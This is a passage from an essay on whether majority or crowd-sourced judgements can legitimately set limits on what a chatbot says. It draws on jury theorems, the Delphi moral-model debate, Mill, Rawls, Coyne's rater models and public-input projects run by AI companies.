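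With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If p is 0.6, the chance of that is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Three people therefore do slightly better than one, and larger groups do much better. But this result depends on both assumptions. The table shows how often the majority is right when both hold, when each voter is right only 40% of the time, and when voters are right 60% of the time on average but tend to make the same mistakes. In the last case, the evidence is sound on 80% of questions, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right on those. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading, and each voter's chance falls to 20%.

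| Voters | Right 60% of the time, independently | Right 40% of the time, independently | Right 60% of the time, with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 80% |

If people do worse than chance on a question, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Shared mistakes also limit how accurate the majority can be, because the same evidence misleads the extra voters too.

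Shared mistakes are hard to avoid. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes will still be correlated if people have seen the same evidence or think in the same language and concepts. A television documentary about neglect in care homes could turn thousands of raters against R2, the reply that recommends a home, even if they never spoke to each other. According to the entry, the claim that huge groups are infallible is untenable, but the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones is easier to defend.

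Bridging agreement, in which people from different groups reach the same judgment, is stronger evidence than agreement within one group. When people who follow different religions and news sources all reject a reply, they are less likely to be making the same mistake than an equally large majority from one group. For the same reason, a thousand raters from a single recruitment website provide weaker evidence than a thousand recruited from varied sources.

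The theorem also needs a correct answer to exist. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this its main metaphysical assumption. It clearly holds for factual questions such as how long people live after moving into a care home, but philosophers disagree about whether it holds for moral questions such as what a daughter owes her father. Sorensen and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. The second test can count a false claim as correct if enough people believe it, as they once believed that the sun goes round the Earth.

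A more precise measure of opinion also isn't evidence about morality. If 54% of a sample accept R3, the reply that a daughter should take her father in, a larger sample will show more exactly how many people accept it, but it won't make those people any more likely to be right.

### The dispute over Delphi

Researchers argued about this when the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released a model called Delphi in October 2021. Users typed in a situation and Delphi gave a moral verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report training it on 1.7 million crowdworker judgements of everyday situations, compiled from existing collections. Delphi judged that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. It matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8% of the situations it hadn't seen.

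The public quickly found worse examples. According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, visitors could easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi, and the website added a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that better accuracy wouldn't have solved the problem. They compare Delphi to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. That worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check, and they call it a category error to treat morality the same way. An average of moral opinions usually reflects the majority or the status quo, and they point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma. A model trained on those people's judgements could learn the prejudice as common sense.

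Talat and colleagues also object that averaging people's judgements leaves out dissent. Americans stopped accepting slavery, and later became more accepting of gay people, because dissenters challenged what most people believed. A model that turns existing judgements into verdicts appeals to the majority without letting anyone argue back, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

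In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi only describes what people think. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the most common opinion would take further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't make.

The survey comparison justifies collecting opinions, but not every use of the results. Jiang and colleagues also had Delphi choose among candidate sentences while another model wrote a story, to make the story more morally positive. Delphi's verdicts then determined what the other model wrote, and a consensus filter controls a chatbot's replies in the same way. A finding that 70% of people reject a reply describes opinion, but a developer who blocks the reply also assumes that chatbots shouldn't say what most people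 reject, and collecting more ratings can't support that assumption.

Talat and colleagues also made a weaker argument, that conflicting judgements can help describe a society but can't be used to derive a moral standard, because the standard would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards principles that are consistent. They draw on the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. He later added that general principles of justice should correct those judgements where necessary. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of judgements and principles reflective equilibrium. On this view, public agreement is evidence, but a good enough argument can outweigh it.

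Delphi itself needed correction of this kind. Jiang and colleagues gave it about 8,000 statements that combined a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with 6% of those about rich, poor and other economic groups. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%, so it may have disagreed with some of the original statements because it treated them as descriptions of the world. After further training on questions about race, gender and similar subjects, its disagreement with the original statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

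By 2025 the two sides had moved closer on practical questions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the judgements Delphi learned from came mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers. They say that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and that models like it need both public judgements and principles imposed from outside.

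Some of Delphi's worst verdicts probably didn't come from the public. It classed committing genocide as okay "if it creates jobs", which presumably no crowdworker had written. Delphi was extrapolating from their judgements to a case they hadn't considered. Any moral weight that public agreement has belongs to the judgements people made, and a developer can't assume that it carries over to an AI judge's predictions about other cases.

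### Mill and the pressure of opinion

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against letting majority opinion limit what people say. Mill feared the pressure of prevailing opinion as well as government censorship, because social pressure reaches further into everyday life and is harder to escape.

His argument covers every possibility. If the unpopular opinion is true, suppressing it deprives people of the truth, and those who suppress it are treating their certainty as proof. If it is partly true, it supplies what the prevailing opinion is missing. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear the true opinion challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.

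Mill also anticipated the problem of shared mistakes. He observed that people trust the opinion of "the world", meaning their own country, class or church, and rarely consider that they would have trusted a different group if they had been born elsewhere. The influences that made someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing.

The usual reply is that a chatbot's answers aren't human speech. If a chatbot won't argue that a daughter should take her father in, nobody goes to prison for making that argument, and the daughter can still hear it from her aunt, read it in a book or ask a different chatbot. Coyne argues that developers also have an interest in how their models talk to people, because they have a reputation to protect and perhaps a right of free speech. Similarly, few people would say a newspaper censors its readers when it declines to print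 a letter.

This argument is persuasive when the boundary affects only a default that the user can change, but less so when the filter also blocks the reply for users who ask for it. A chatbot has no right to speak, but that does little to justify the filter, because Mill was mainly concerned about what listeners lose. He thought that silencing an opinion robs the people who might have heard it, including those who would have rejected it.

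If one newspaper rejects a letter, another might print it. But if a few companies answer most people's questions and all of them train on the same consensus, asking a different chatbot won't help. OpenAI describes a model's defaults as powerful and gives this as a reason to ask the public about them. Mill's argument gives more support to having several different defaults, with a way to request the views each one leaves out, than to giving the public a role in setting defaults.

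Mill accepted some limits on speech. He thought a newspaper may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. The likely harm in those circumstances justifies the limit, regardless of how many people dislike the claim. A developer could apply the same principle by blocking replies that are dangerous in a particular conversation and allowing those that are merely unpopular.

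### Extension, evidence or authority

The public might be entitled to decide where the boundary lies even if it is often wrong. Whether it is entitled depends on what raters are doing when they mark a reply. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every reply. InstructGPT largely worked this way. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

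Under the evidence model, designers have reason to listen to raters because the raters know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or it may be what the raters' community considers offensive.

Under the authority model, the designers have reason to comply with the raters' judgments because of who the raters are. Coyne compares a panel of raters to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer. A single rater has no such authority, but a panel might acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions.

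These models lead to different ways of running a survey:

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should judge | People who judge as the designers would | Experts on matters of fact; a representative sample, or people who know the community well, on its standards | A random, representative sample of the population |
| What disagreement means | Somebody has misread the designers' wishes | On facts, somebody is wrong; on standards, the community is divided, and the split is part of the answer | People want different things, and a fair rule has to settle it |
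| When the company may override | Whenever it disagrees | When it has better evidence | Only on grounds that it set out beforehand |

Suppose the company's staff dislike R3, which 54% of the public accept. Under the extension model, they can remove it. Under the evidence model, they have learned that the public is almost evenly divided, and they still have to decide what to do. Under the authority model with majority rule, they must keep R3.

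Coyne thinks that different questions call for different ways of deciding what a chatbot should say. A company can choose its chatbot's tone itself. For medical questions, it should consult people with relevant knowledge, and for offensive language, a cross-section of the community. On political controversies, where reasonable people continue to disagree, it should let a representative public decide. The woman's question would need at least two of these methods. Specialists can say how residents fare in care homes, but it seems the public should decide whether a chatbot may tell a daughter that she owes her father a home.

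One of Coyne's examples is more doubtful. He suggests letting the public decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that the question has a factual answer, but argues that a refusal raises concerns about democratic legitimacy. Yet if a majority can make a chatbot withhold a well-established fact because many people dislike it, the same majority could make it withhold others. The public has a stronger claim to decide how a chatbot handles disputed values than to decide whether it reports established facts.

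Random selection is also a fairly weak basis for authority. Coyne admits that nobody votes for the panel and that only the designers consent to it. Courts use randomly chosen juries, but those juries belong to a legal system that citizens can change through elections. A panel that a company recruits is not part of such a system, and people in countries the panel doesn't cover have even less reason to accept its decisions.

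Companies can run into trouble by mixing the models. Authority and evidence are fairly compatible, since people may respect a jury both because it was fairly chosen and because it tends to reach the right verdict. But authority conflicts with extension, because a company can't treat raters as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that a company which claims to follow the public while keeping control may engage in "responsibility laundering", where the public appears to share the blame for the company's decisions when something goes wrong. Talat and colleagues had a similar worry about Delphi, whose judgments seemed to represent the people's views although no particular person or organisation was accountable for them.

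### Terms that different worldviews can accept

A company might gain more authority by choosing rules that people have good reason to accept, whatever they believe about religion or morality. Rawls developed this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He assumed that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life, even when they all reason carefully. It would therefore be unfair to base the society's fundamental rules on any one of these worldviews. People should each be able to support the rules for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic may support freedom of religion because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not interfere in such matters.

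Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, which people support on principle, from a truce, which they accept only because they aren't strong enough to win and will break when they are. He didn't want to find that consensus by polling people and keeping the most popular views. A high acceptability share could reflect either a consensus or a truce, because a person who tolerates a reply on principle gives it the same mark as one who has given up arguing.

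Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers need to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than discover the true morality and build it into their systems. He considered three ways of finding such principles. Developers could look for values that people already support for different reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. They could ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", another of Rawls's ideas, where nobody knows their position in society. Or they could combine people's actual views by voting or another method of social choice.

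In the earlier example of the three groups, most of groups B and C reject R2, while most people in every group accept R1, the careful reply. Behind a veil of ignorance, people don't know which group they will belong to. Someone in that position who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose R1, even though R2 has more support overall. Someone willing to gamble on being in group A might still choose R2. Rawls thought that people should avoid the gamble when the stakes are as high as they are in choosing the basic rules of their society, but it isn't obvious that the stakes are that high for a chatbot's advice.

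An overlapping consensus is probably easier to find for rules than for individual replies. Groups A, B and C will never agree about R4, the reply that God forbids leaving a parent to strangers. But they might all accept a rule that a chatbot should explain a religious view accurately to anyone who asks and shouldn't press it on anyone who hasn't asked.

Using Rawls here faces two serious objections. First, he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which people can't easily leave, whereas anyone can stop using a chatbot. The comparison will become stronger if people come to depend on chatbots for schoolwork, medical advice or dealings with the government. Second, he looked for agreement only among "reasonable" worldviews, meaning those whose followers are willing to live with others on fair terms. Somebody has to decide which worldviews qualify, and a company could easily exclude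 its critics' worldviews.

### Who has the last word

None of the projects in this field has given the public final approval of a chatbot's boundary. Participants in OpenAI's study judged individual prompts, and OpenAI decided in an internal review which changes to adopt. The participants never voted on the final proposals, although OpenAI thinks the only way to be sure what they want is to ask them directly. Participants in Anthropic's project voted on principles but never approved the edited constitution.

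OpenAI also limited the public's influence in advance. The Model Spec ranks instructions by importance, and participants had the least influence over those near the top because the company was less willing to change them, especially the rules that apply across its whole platform.

In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated its participants mainly as a source of evidence about public preferences, and it is fairly open about this. It says that one of its main aims was to make its decisions more legitimate, but it lists legitimacy among the study's limitations because people may find a partly automated process hard to follow. It begins its report by saying that "No single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a process in which one institution makes every final decision.

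OpenAI has reasonable arguments for keeping control. Its review considered the risk of mass manipulation, which participants couldn't see in a single response, along with the company's safety policy, the practical limits of running the product, and whether the model could reliably work out what a user intends. Companies also have a legal reason to keep control. If a majority wanted a chatbot to defame a politician, the company would still have to answer for it in court. And a public panel disbands after the survey, so only the company is left to deal with the harm.

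Critics can accept all of this and still object to the way the company uses its control. The company can explain a risk that participants didn't know about and ask them again, or name the law that forbids something. If it can override a public decision for any reason, that decision is only advice. Talat and colleagues' demand for transparency and a right to object applies to a company as much as to a model. On some subjects, the company might do better to say openly that it is asking for advice than to hold a vote whose result it can ignore. Coyne notes that it may be desirable for developers to keep responsibility, so that somebody can be held to account.

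### A boundary set by law

Governments can decide what AI systems may say instead of leaving the decision to companies. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity.

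The main reply to Mill is that people who dislike one company's filter can switch to another company. That reply fails when the boundary is a law, because a law covers every provider in the country. But a law can have checks that a company's policy usually lacks. Legislators can debate it in public, courts can interpret it or strike it down, and voters can replace the people who passed it. The authority a law gains this way depends on whether those checks exist. Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that wrote these rules, and a provider that let users argue for removing that government would risk breaking them. Some of the prohibitions may well have wide public support, but that support doesn't give people a way to change the rules if they come to disagree.

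Where these checks work, a legislature has a much stronger claim than a company's survey to set limits for everyone. But laws are too general to be a good way to decide what a chatbot should tell a woman about her father. Democratic countries generally leave most advice and opinion to individuals, and an elected majority can narrow what people hear just as a surveyed majority can.

### What could make a boundary more legitimate

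A company could do several things to give a public boundary more authority without handing over every decision.

It could start by letting people deliberate before they vote. Participants would hear from specialists, care-home residents and families, learn about the risks that worry the company, and discuss the alternatives. Deliberation could also improve their judgement. In the example of shared mistakes, a large majority was right on 80% of questions. If a briefing corrected the misleading evidence on half of the remaining questions, and most participants then got those right, the figure would rise to 90%. But discussion can also spread mistakes, particularly if the company chooses the speakers. An independent organiser and a secret final vote would reduce that risk.

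Ratification would deal with the problem of rewriting. After editing the text, the company could show a fresh sample of people the final version, with examples of how the model behaves under it, and ask whether they accept it. The vote would only be meaningful if the company had to revise the text when people rejected it. A random sample of 1,000 would measure overall support to within about 3 percentage points, though the company would need to recruit extra members of small groups to measure their support. The project on mental health conversations already did part of this when it put its reworded objectives to a vote, but it didn't ask the public to approve the experts' rules.

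When a company overrides the public, it could publish the proposal it rejected, the level of public support and its reason. OpenAI did some of this when it released its data and explained why it hadn't adopted two popular changes. It would be better to list the acceptable grounds for rejection before the survey, because a company that chooses them afterwards can always find one to justify its decision.

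Users also need a way to appeal. A person who believes a filter wrongly blocked a reply, or a community that believes the boundary misrepresents it, could request a review by people outside the product team. Talat and colleagues point to European data protection law, which lets people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights or legitimate interests. Most blocked replies wouldn't qualify, but a company could offer a similar procedure voluntarily. It would also have to tell users when a filter had blocked a reply. Appeals are less useful when the boundary was used as a reward in training, because there may be no particular decision to reverse.

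A boundary should also expire. If the public's marks lapsed after two years, the company would have to collect new ones, and people who had lost the previous vote would know when they could try again. This matters for authority as well as accuracy, because people accept losing an election more readily when they know there will be another. But a minority that loses every vote gains little from this.

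For that reason, some limits should be out of the majority's reach, as constitutional rights are in many countries. These limits would stop a majority from allowing some things, such as help with planning a murder, and from blocking others, such as emergency advice, information about a user's legal rights, or harmless replies in a minority's dialect. Human rights are the obvious source for such limits, because people with very different worldviews already support them. Even so, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the Universal Declaration prohibits slavery and so overrules anyone who supports it. Majority support can't be the justification for that prohibition, since it would have to stand even where most people wanted slavery.
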